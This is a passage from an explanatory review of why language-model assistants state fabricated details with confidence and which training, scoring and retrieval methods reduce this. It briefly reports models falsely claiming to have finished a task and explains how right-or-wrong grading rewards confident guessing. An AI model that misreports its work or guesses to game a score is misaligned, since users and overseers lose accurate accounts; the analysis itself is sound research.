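A comparison that uses all ten framings is less sensitive to the extremes. The last three, which ask how to do something, had a combined fabrication rate of about 45% over 83 requests. The other seven, which ask for the work to be done, had a rate of about 58% over 187 requests. The gap is 13 points, with a rough interval of 5 to 20. This grouping was also chosen after looking at the results, but the gap makes it fairly likely that wording has a real effect, though probably one smaller than 21 points.

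The approval explanation fits less well. A request from a tech lead is the clearest case of approved work, but its fabrication rate was close to the average, and the bare instruction, which gives no sign of approval, had a higher rate. Another possible explanation is that "How do I …?" can be answered with "You can't", while "Write the implementation" calls for code. That would resemble Usman's finding that GPT-5.5 invented a reaction far more often when a form required one.

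If the genre explanation is right, the documentation framing should produce more fabrication than the forum-style question ("How can I …? Minimal working example."), because internal documentation seldom mentions that a package doesn't exist, while people answering questions on programming forums sometimes do. The documentation framing did produce more, by 15 points, but a rough interval for that gap runs from −1 to 31 points, so it could be zero. The two framings also differ in who seems to be asking and why, which could contribute to any gap.

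Any effect of framing was small compared with the effect of the request's subject. Models fabricated in response to 94% of requests for nonexistent JavaScript packages, 33% of requests for nonexistent Java features, and 14% of requests with a misspelled package name.

Dasu and colleagues could settle much of this by running every request in all ten framings, so that each request serves as its own control. That would take 45,900 responses.

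### The same subject in several genres

No published experiment seems to have compared how many details models fabricate when they cover one subject in an encyclopedia entry, a review, a forum answer and a press release. Some studies change the genre and the subject together, as Naser did when he asked for "recent" and "seminal" papers. Others keep the subject the same but vary the genre of what the model reads rather than what it writes.

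For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about each in five styles: news, social media, encyclopedia, corporate document and blog. They then trained several base models on ordinary web text mixed with a small share of these documents, and tested the models on questions about the events.

Leaving out all the news stories, or all the blog posts, made little difference to how much the models learned, although four other styles remained each time. Training on plain outlines of the facts worked worst, even though the models memorized most of the outlines.

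The models also got better at multiple-choice questions about events that were missing from their training data. They may have learned what kind of answer suits this kind of invented event, much as a model might learn a genre prior. Kirchenbauer and colleagues didn't measure fabrication, and they couldn't separate this kind of learning from real knowledge of the facts. They suspect that the invented events overlap more than intended.

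In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) used the same documents to test four open models, giving them a question together with one document that contained the answer. The models almost never answered correctly without a document, and their results with one depended heavily on its style.

| Style of the document | Correct answers (%) |
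|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 80.4 |
| Blog | 71.1 |
| News | 69.7 |
| Corporate document | 63.4 |
| Social media | 53.2 |

Ross and colleagues attribute the differences to genre itself. As in the study of framings, each question came with a document in only one style, but this study had about 550 questions per style, so the differences are much less likely to be due to luck. A more likely problem is that encyclopedia entries state facts more plainly than social media posts do. The researchers checked that GPT-4o could find the answer in each document, but they tested weaker models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so the low score for social media doesn't show that the models made more things up.

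A change of genre can also make errors harder to count. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of the claims were true, 1.2% were shown to be false, and the sources couldn't settle another 30.5%. The share of true claims is over 21 points below the accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. That gap doesn't show that writing articles leads models to fabricate more, because so many claims were unsettled and the two tests cover different subjects.

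Using FictionalQA's events would avoid most of these problems, because their outlines list the facts. A researcher could train a base model on some of the events, then prompt it with headings or web addresses that signal a news story, a blog post or an encyclopedia entry about each event. If the genre explanation is right, the kinds of detail will change with the heading, and so will the values the model invents for events it has never seen. Repeating the test after post-training would show whether the assistant still follows the genre or writes much the same way under every heading.

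## Why do assistants still state fabricated details with confidence?

A base model writes "born on March 7" without hedging because biographies usually state birth dates that way. Developers can change this in post-training by teaching an assistant to decline or to mark a guess as a guess. Yet in the test of impossible programming requests, about two-thirds of the fabrications came with no caveat.

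### A flat sentence can come from a low probability

Suppose a user asks for Colin Merivale's birthday, and the assistant has no information about him. The words "Colin Merivale was born on" are easy to predict and get probabilities near 100%. For the date, the assistant gives a probability of 3% to January 1, 2% to June 15 and 1.5% to March 7. The other 362 dates share the remaining 93.5%, or about 0.26% each. The software then picks a date, say June 15, and the user reads "Colin Merivale was born on June 15."

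A model might give March 14 a probability of 99% as Einstein's birthday, and give only 2% to the date it states for another person. Both sentences would have the same form, because the wording reflects how people write about birthdays and doesn't show how probable the date is.

Hedges like "around" and "reportedly" don't automatically fix this, because writers used them on the training pages to express their own doubt. A base model should therefore tend to write "c. 1340" for a medieval merchant and an exact date for a modern executive, even if it has learned nothing about either.

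Asking again doesn't always expose the guess, because the answer also depends on how the software picks tokens. Most systems have a setting called temperature, and lowering it favors the more likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability, then rescales the results to total 100%. If the date were a single token, January 1 would rise from 3% to about 23%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the user would get January 1 every time, even though it would still have only a 3% chance of being right.

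If the software samples from the model's probabilities as they are, asking the same question several times is a better test of the model's confidence. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates will give three different dates in three attempts about 99% of the time, while one that puts 90% on a single wrong date will do so less than 3% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai therefore point to low confidence, unlike the small models' firm mistakes about strangers.

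### How post-training can disturb calibration

Kalai and colleagues compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster whose stated chances of rain match how often it rains. It rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance, and the same holds for every other percentage. GPT-4 became less calibrated during reinforcement learning.

Right-or-wrong rewards could by themselves make a model overconfident. Suppose that, given the model's information about a question, answer A has a 40% chance of being right, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. If the model picks answers at those rates, it is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of the time. If it always picks A, it is right 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers will therefore push the probability of picking A towards 100%, although A is still right only 40% of the time.

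The GPT-4 results come from one 2023 model and cover only multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence about the dates a current assistant writes in a biography. Even a calibrated model would need a way to express uncertainty in words, and stating the probability sounds odd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

A vaguer answer would often be more natural. If a model puts 60% of its probability on autumn but no more than 2% on any one date, "sometime in autumn" is a much safer answer than "September 30". But a test that asks for the date will usually mark the vaguer answer wrong.

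### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best response under the right-or-wrong grading that most benchmarks use, whatever probabilities the model assigns. Declining always scores zero. Every question has at least one answer that scores a point, so some answer must have a positive probability of being right, and that answer has a positive expected score.

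A test that doesn't penalize wrong answers rewards guessing. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. The second model scores 64 points to the first's 60, although it has made 36 false statements. If each wrong answer cost a point, the first model would still have 60 points and the second would have 28.

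More generally, if a wrong answer costs k points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p).

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and setting the penalty to k = t/(1 − t). Declining always scores 0, and the expected score of answering simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score of answering under four penalties.

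| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

The one exception among the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined is WildBench, which uses requests from real users and has a language model score each response from 1 to 10. Even there, the researchers think "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response with some hallucination. On several of the other benchmarks, a language model also grades the answers and may sometimes accept a wrong one, which slightly increases the reward for guessing.

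Results from real models show how much the scoring rule matters. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 short questions about Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951. They reported how often each model declined to answer and how often it was wrong when it answered. The table converts these figures into shares of all questions. The last column subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is the same as a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

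| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 43.3 | 4.1 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8 | 40.1 | 20.0 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6 | 11.6 | 56.8 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.1 | 17.9 | 52.0 | 12.2 |

GPT-4o wins easily if only right answers count, and Llama 3.1 405B wins if each wrong answer loses a point. The two 70-billion-parameter models are the most interesting pair because they also have the same developer. An ordinary leaderboard would show only that the newer one, Llama 3.3, gave about ten percentage points more right answers, but the model also gave 22 points more wrong ones.

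This fits the incentive argument but doesn't prove it. Kalai and colleagues show what the common scoring rules reward, but they don't show how strongly those rules shaped any particular model. A developer could have other reasons to reduce refusals, such as complaints from users who got "I don't know" to easy questions. Developers also use training to encourage refusals. Google's report on its Gemma 2 models, for instance, mentions including examples that do this to reduce hallucination.

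### The signal that a name is unfamiliar

To decline only when it lacks the facts, an assistant needs an internal signal that they are missing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, mostly in the two-billion-parameter version.

They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder to examine the model's internal activity at the last token of each name. This tool breaks the activity down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once.

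Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best ones worked for all four kinds of name and were in the model's middle layers. The feature for unknown names was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented basketball player, and on slightly altered real names such as "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time, and removing it from the model made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to make up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that the unmodified model had declined.

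The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Strengthening it made the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name attend less to that name, even when the name was famous.

The researchers found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. This helps explain why a base model can contain a signal that it lacks a fact and still make up a date.

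There are two reasons to doubt that this is a complete account of refusals. The changes were around twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

A bigger problem for fabricated details is that the signal concerns the name, not the particular fact. A player counts as known if the model gets his team and birthplace right, even if it can't correctly name his university. If familiarity with the name holds back refusals, moderately well-known people may be the riskiest subjects, because their names would seem familiar enough for the assistant to answer while many of the details were still missing. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this directly, and they excluded names that fell between known and unknown, which include many of the cases that would show it.

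They did find a separate feature that tracks doubt about an answer. In the chat version of an older Gemma model, it was more active just before a wrong answer than before a right one. Comparing its activity before one wrong and one right answer would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model answered all of these questions, so some information about the coming mistake was present but didn't lead to a refusal.

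In ordinary web text, this feature was most active on sentences such as "His condition was not disclosed" and on reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. These are standard phrases for a missing fact in news stories, much like "date of birth unknown" in biographies. It would be useful to know whether strengthening the feature makes an assistant write such phrases in a news story, since the assistant could then mark a missing fact while keeping to the conventions of the genre.

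An assistant's reports about its own knowledge don't reliably reflect these signals. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it favored "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature raised the score of "yes" only slightly further.

### Invented species and invented shops

If an unfamiliar name triggers refusals, models should be good at declining questions about things that don't exist. Bang and colleagues tested this with two sets of invented names. The first has 8,000 animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, with names made by mixing parts of real ones. The second has 1,950 businesses, events and products that language models made up, and the researchers searched the web to check that none existed. A prompt might ask the model to describe a printer from the brand "JetPrintIMIO". The table shows how often five of the 13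 models treated the invented thing as real.

| Model | Mixed names of species and medicines (%) | Made-up businesses, events and products (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.1 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 |

All five models did much worse on the mixed names. The familiarity account offers one explanation, because every part of a mixed name comes from a real one and might partly activate the known-name signal. But species names are also more informative. "Penapis lusitanica" combines a real genus with a word that means "Portuguese", so a model can say something plausible about it from the name alone. The web also barely mentions huge numbers of real species, so a model that declined to answer about every unfamiliar one would often be wrong to do so.

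Averaged over the two sets, acceptance of invented names ranged from 6.9% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86.4% for Mistral 7B. Much of this range may reflect how readily the models answer questions in general rather than how well they spot invented names. Llama 3.1 405B also declined more than half of the questions about real Wikipedia pages. Llama 3.3 70B declined 20% of those questions and accepted 41% of the invented names, while Llama 3.1 70B declined 52% and accepted 24%.

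Readiness to answer only partly explains why models accept invented names. GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo both declined fewer than 5% of the real questions, but GPT-4o accepted 42% of the invented names and Mistral Nemo accepted 83%. GPT-4o was evidently much better at telling real names from invented ones.

The models differed in a similar way on questions about real pages. GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo rarely declined to answer, however obscure the page was. Llama 3.1 405B declined more often as pages became more obscure, and its error rate on the questions it did answer stayed fairly steady. This is roughly what one would expect if it tended to decline when it didn't know the answer, although it was far too cautious overall.

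### Right, wrong and missing answers in 2026

Newer models do much better on a test that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer earns zero. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three of the models tested scored above zero.

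Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now has the best score, 54, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. This version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so models have probably improved more than these scores reflect.

The models near the top differ much more than the index shows. Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 10%.

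Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. If c is the percentage of right answers, then c − 0.11(100 − c) = 54, so c is about 59. The table shows rounded results for both models and the scores they would get under three different penalties for a wrong answer.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partial (%) | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
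|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it also makes more than four times as many false statements. By the same definition, its hallucination rate is about 69% (22 out of 32), which means that when it failed to give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. Only about a quarter of all the answers it gave were wrong.

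Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It wasn't among the top three on the index, so it can't have got more than about 49% of the questions right, and it left roughly half of them without a full answer. A user who wants few falsehoods would choose it, even though it would rank far behind Fable 5.1 on an ordinary accuracy test.

Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's earlier model, shows the same pattern as its successor. *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked first for accuracy on the original version of the test but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers. The successor went further in that direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. On factual questions without web access, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly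 lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The model made more false statements because it didn't have to be as sure before it answered, and post-training can move that threshold. Missing knowledge can't explain the change, since a model that gives more right answers presumably has more facts available, or at least uses them more readily. The same system card reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to make up inputs it hadn't received or to claim falsely that it had finished a task, so progress on one kind of fabrication doesn't guarantee progress on another.

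### From a short question to a whole document

All of these scores come from short questions with one answer, where declining is easy. Declining is harder when a user requests a biography, because the assistant can write most of it accurately but still has to guess the birth date, leave it out, or say it is uncertain.

The best available comparison is again from Bang and colleagues, who also asked their 13 models for answers of at least a paragraph, such as a description of a character in an Indonesian novel. Every model declined these long questions less often than the short ones. Llama 3.1 405B's rate fell from 56.8% to 8.9%, and Claude 3 Sonnet's fell from 56.7% to 6.9%. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the short questions covered pages at every level of obscurity, while the long ones left out the more obscure half to avoid too many refusals.

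Neither short nor long answers were consistently more accurate. Llama 3.1 405B answered 73% of short questions correctly, but Wikipedia supported only 57% of the claims in its long answers. For GPT-4o, the figures were 55% for short questions and 71% for long answers. These differences are weak evidence because the two tests count different things, and the software that checked the long answers agreed with people only 77% of the time. Still, a model can choose which facts to mention in a long answer, which it can't do when answering a short question. If it chose well, it would write about what it knew and leave out the rest.

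The benefit of leaving out a doubtful detail depends on how the document is scored. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, nine of them true, and the assistant could add a birth date that it would almost certainly get wrong. A wrong date would lower the share of true claims from 90% to about 82%, so a score like FActScore discourages adding it. A score that counts only the number of true claims gives a tiny reward for adding the date, because it might be right. If the score fails any document with a false claim, the date makes no difference to this biography, which already has one, but a wrong date would make an otherwise accurate biography fail.

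The incentive argument is therefore weaker for long texts than for short questions, provided that the scorer checks the facts. During post-training, the scorer may be a person comparing two biographies or a reward model that imitates such people's judgments. Checking a stranger's birth date takes longer than noticing that one biography lacks it. If people tend to prefer the fuller version, training will favor including details that nobody checks. That seems plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

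The familiarity signal may also be less useful in a long document. Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's activity on the user's question and counted stock refusal phrases in the response, so their results show how a model decides whether to answer. An assistant asked to write about a fairly well-known chemist has good reason to accept. By the time it reaches her doctoral degree, the preceding text is a normal biography full of confident statements, and the most likely next words are a university and a year. These experiments do not show that lacking the fact can stop the model at that stage.

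Omissions are more obvious in some genres than in others. Few readers of a short biography will notice that it doesn't mention a university, but a press release without a quotation from an executive looks unfinished, and a page on a review site without a rating looks broken. An assistant that declines to guess when asked directly might therefore leave a chemist's university out of a biography but still invent a quotation from a chief executive for a press release, even though it knows equally little about both.

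Researchers could check this by asking an assistant for each detail separately, then requesting the complete document in a new conversation. They would count the details that the assistant said it didn't know when asked directly but supplied in the document. If these were more common in press releases than in biographies, the difference would come from the form, because the assistant would have admitted in both cases that it didn't know.

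## What reduces fabricated details, and at what cost?

An assistant can avoid stating a false birth date by omitting the date or by giving the correct one. Under the genre explanation, omitting it means weakening the model's tendency to include a date because the genre calls for one, while correcting it means changing which date the model picks. Developers can try to do either by changing the training text, how the model generates answers, or the post-training.

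### Labeling where training text comes from

Cleaning a summarization dataset reduces unsupported details but throws away much of the text. Source tagging keeps the text and labels each document at the start with its origin or type.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text labeled with tags called control codes. Given the code "Horror" and the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider. Given the code "Reviews" and the same opening, it wrote that the knife did its job well, added "Rating: 4.0", and described a husband who cut up his own meat with it.

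This is one of the clearest illustrations of the slot claim, because only the label changed and a rating appeared. But it is a single published example. The training reviews came from Amazon and probably always included a rating line, which makes them more regular than most review pages.

Web addresses also worked as tags, even when the pages didn't exist. Given an invented CNN address, dated September 2007, about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model described talks between George W. Bush and Tony Blair, with quotations, although Blair had left office that June. It produced the same publication time, 10:51 AM, for two other invented addresses from 2018, one for CNN and one for an entertainment site. A tag can therefore prompt fabricated details as well as discourage them.

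Tags can also help a model learn more facts. In a 2024 study, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed synthetic biographies with seven times as much text about people who appeared too rarely to learn. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, this mixing cut the amount the model learned per parameter by a factor of up to 20. When a special token marked the useful biographies, the reduction was only a factor of two. The model didn't need to be told that the token meant "useful". A model that knows more birth dates has to guess fewer of them, so tagging affects which dates it writes. This gives no reason to expect the model to include fewer dates in biographies of people it doesn't know about.

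*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to real web text. Its method, MeCo, puts the site's domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. The model isn't trained to predict the domain name. The last 10% matters because a model trained with domain names throughout averaged only 50.3% on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model and 56.7% for MeCo. MeCo's score matched that of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Replacing the domain names with random strings worked equally well, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together.

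After training, a user can put a web address before a prompt. On a test of everyday knowledge, MeCo's accuracy was 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. Putting Wikipedia's address before the prompt also made toxic text less common. But Gao and colleagues did not measure fabrication.

Their closest test to a measure of fabricated details was TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions. *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) used the same test on a model trained with tags for a document's source, its content type and how quickly it goes out of date. The table gives the scores of three models with about 1.6 billion parameters each.

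| Model | No tag in the prompt | Tag for a fact-checking site or official FAQ | Tag for opinion on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 35.2 | 37.1 | – |
| MeCo | 38.5 | 40.1 | – |
| KoCo | 36.6 | 40.4 | 34.8 |

Li and colleagues describe KoCo's result as reducing hallucination, but the test measures whether a model repeats popular myths. Repeating a myth means copying a falsehood rather than inventing one, so the result is little evidence about invented birth dates. The MeCo result is also weaker than it looks. The ordinary model gained slightly more from the web address than the MeCo model did, and at three other model sizes, MeCo scored lower than the ordinary model when neither was given an address.

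If the genre explanation is right, a tag for a reliable source could have mixed effects. An encyclopedia tag might make the model less likely to repeat myths but more likely to give dates and population figures, including some it doesn't know.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, came closer to testing genre by using WebOrganizer's topics and formats as tags. Those tags didn't speed up training. Full web addresses did, although the researchers couldn't reproduce MeCo's improvement. Topic and format tags were better for steering what the model wrote, especially when the researchers amplified their effect:

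score = score without tag + γ × (score with tag − score without tag)

The setting γ multiplies the tag's effect on each word's score, so γ = 1 leaves that effect unchanged. If a tag raises the score of the word "makeup" from 1 to 3, then γ = 2 raises it to 5. With the tag for a personal blog about fashion and γ = 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because of "his taste in makeup". At γ = 4, the reason it gave was too much jewelry. With no tag, it wrote that Caesar had tried to become king, so the strengthened tag overrode an answer the model could otherwise give. The tag changed both topic and format, and the mention of makeup probably came from the topic.

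For more serious prompts, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the continuations for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. A strengthened tag for history articles raised the average rating from 5.35 to 7.15 out of 10. The researchers didn't report correctness separately, so a continuation could have scored higher while containing more invented details.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, later found that more specific topic and format labels do speed up training, but none of their nine benchmarks measures fabrication. A crawl already records each page's address, whereas another model has to read every document to produce these labels. Developers already use tags at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model trained with tags for content type, language, domain and source. Giving that model the same facts under several tags would test both parts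 of the genre explanation, though post-training may have weakened their effect.

### Giving a decade instead of a date

A less specific claim is more likely to be true. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) uses this idea in a test called GRANOLA, which accepts correct answers at several levels of detail. One of the paper's prompts instructs the model to answer at a level of detail that fits its uncertainty, or to say that it doesn't know.

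Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure what a vaguer claim loses. They count how many people in Wikidata, a public database, fit each claim:

information = 1 − log(people who fit the claim) / log(all people)

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28.

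The same formula works for birth dates. The table assumes, for simplicity, that these people's births are spread evenly over 200 years. The chances of being right are made up.

| Claim | People who fit | Information | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born on March 7, 1931 | 169 | 0.69 | 5% |
| Born in 1931 | 62,000 | 0.32 | 40% |
| Born in the 1930s | 618,000 | 0.18 | 90% |
| No claim | 12.4 million | 0 | – |

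In 100 biographies like this, exact dates would give 5 true claims and 95 false ones, while decades would give 90 true and 10 false. A decade has only about a quarter of the information in a date, but the 90 true decades together have nearly five times as much as the 5 true dates. Most of the detail lost by switching to decades would be false. The switch loses more true information when the model is more likely to get the date right. If that chance were 60%, switching would discard more true information than it kept.

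Goren and colleagues automated this for whole documents. The model writes a response, splits it into claims and rates its confidence in each. For a doubtful claim, it writes a series of vaguer versions, and the software keeps the most specific one whose confidence is above a set threshold. The model then rewrites the response from the selected claims.

They tested five models on FActScore's biographies and compared the results with deleting doubtful claims. Their main measure was the area under a curve of error rate against information kept, where a smaller area is better. Backing off reduced the area by 21% on average and by 36% for GPT-5.2. They also told the models to match the level of detail to their certainty as they wrote. When the same amount of information was kept, the share of unsupported claims was an average of 12 percentage points higher with this simpler method.

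Because the method relies on the model's own confidence, it keeps a wrong date when that confidence is high, as it was when the small models wrote about strangers. The extra steps also take about as much time as having a model reason for longer. Human and AI judges generally preferred the vaguer texts to the originals, though how strongly depended on the model.

Vague answers can also hide gaps in a model's knowledge. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) proposes a similar method but warns that it could make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommends reporting both how much detail remains and how much of that detail is supported. For example, a biography that places every event "in the twentieth century" would contain few errors but tell readers little about when things happened.

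Backing off makes a detail less specific, but the genre still requires it, so a biography still gives an approximate birth date. This works well for dates, places and quantities because they have natural broader categories. A quotation from an executive has no such category, and a reference as vague as "a paper by some engineers" is useless.

### Deleting claims to meet a target

The methods above need a confidence threshold, which a developer can set using examples that people have checked. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique for controlling error rates.

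Suppose people have checked 99 biographies that a model wrote. For each one, the software finds the lowest confidence threshold that would remove every false claim. It sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If it then deletes every claim with confidence below that threshold from a new biography, there is at least a 90% chance that no false claims remain.

The guarantee applies only if the new subjects resemble the checked ones, so a threshold based on famous chemists carries no guarantee for obscure ones. It also holds on average, so it may fail more often for some kinds of subject than for others. Requiring a biography to have no errors can also remove many true claims. If more than a tenth of the checked biographies contain a confident error, the threshold has to rise above the confidence of some of those errors, which excludes many true claims as well.

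Deleting a claim can remove the context that another claim depends on. If software removes the claim that an actor appeared in a film but keeps a description of the film, the description no longer belongs in her biography. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites doubtful claims in less specific terms instead of deleting them, and reports the expected trade-off between accuracy and detail on two sets of short questions.

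Deletion addresses the genre's demand for a detail, but only after the model has made one up. The model still writes a university and a year for the chemist, and the software then removes them. In genres where readers notice the gap, such as a press release with no quotation, someone then has to supply the missing part.

### Leaving a visible gap

A placeholder such as "[quotation from the chief executive]" marks where a detail belongs so that someone who knows it can fill it in. Placeholders suit details that only the user could have, like a quotation, a sales figure or the name at the top of a résumé. They are less reliable for the birth date of a moderately well-known chemist, because the model first has to detect that it lacks the date.

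None of the studies here tests placeholders directly. The nearest evidence comes from *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which tested five models on factual questions and on versions of the same questions that left out who or what they were about. The models asked for clarification or refused in only 33.7% of the incomplete cases and answered the rest. The rate was similar for all five.

| Outcome | Complete question (%) | Subject removed (%) |
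|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9 | 31.8 |
| Wrong answer | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Clarification or refusal | 1.7 | 33.7 |

The share of wrong answers fell slightly, but only because the models answered fewer questions. The error rate among the answers they gave rose from 39% to 52%. An assistant that usually keeps writing when the subject of a question is missing probably won't leave a gap where a quotation is missing unless its instructions allow it.

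A developer can easily make a form field optional, accept "unknown" as a value, or tell the model to put brackets around anything the user didn't supply. Changing the form seems promising because a required field led GPT-5.5 to invent reactions in Usman's test. The main drawback is that the user has to finish the document, but a bracket is much easier to spot than a plausible false number.

### Looking the detail up

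Retrieval gives the model documents, often from a web search, before or while it writes. The model can then fill in a detail, such as a date, with a fact instead of a guess. In OpenAI's tests of biographies, web access cut the share of false claims by about three-quarters for both gpt-5-thinking and o3.

Giving a model a source has less effect on its tendency to add details that the genre usually includes. A page about a chemist may give her employer but not her birth date, and the model may still add one because biographies usually do. The models that wrote basketball reports and news summaries were given sources, yet they added streaks and dates that the sources didn't contain.

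Retrieval is weakest where fabrication is most likely, as PerplexityAI's biographies of little-known people showed. A search for Lantern & Rye, an invented restaurant, might return a real one with a similar name, and the model could then give Lantern & Rye the real restaurant's rating. That error would be harder to catch than an ordinary guess because it would come with a source.

Checking claims afterwards has the same limit. The software Goren and colleagues used to score their results searched Wikipedia for each claim and marked the claim unsupported if it found no evidence. A developer who used such a checker to edit biographies would remove false claims, but also many true ones about people Wikipedia barely covers.

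References, court cases and software packages have registries, so a program can check whether an item exists before showing it to the user. This catches a paper that was never written, but misses a real paper that doesn't support the claim. It also misses an invented package name that an attacker has since registered. A strict check would also have rejected useful references, because many of the citations that Naser's software couldn't match were probably real.

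Checking references against a registry doesn't change why the model wrote them. If the software rejects an invented paper and prompts the model for another, a model that lacks the facts will guess again. Repeated attempts might eventually produce a real paper, but not necessarily one about the right subject. Letting the model return fewer references than the user requested would be safer. A registry check also can't verify a reviewer's experience with a kettle, because no registry records it.

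### Training models to leave things out

Post-training can teach a model to abstain instead of writing a false detail. One way is to edit the example answers, removing facts the model hasn't learned or replacing them with "I don't know". *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training on human-written documents with training on documents the model generated itself, after doubtful claims were filtered out of them. According to its subtitle, models' internal beliefs can improve factuality. Training on the model's own documents avoids teaching it to state facts it never learned, but it can't add new facts and could reinforce confident errors.

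The other way is to deduct points for wrong answers during reinforcement learning, using a scoring rule like the one Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. The size of the drawback depends on how the model's confidence is distributed. Suppose a well-calibrated model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, 60% on each of another 30, and 10% on each of the last 20.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
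|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 80 | 65.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |

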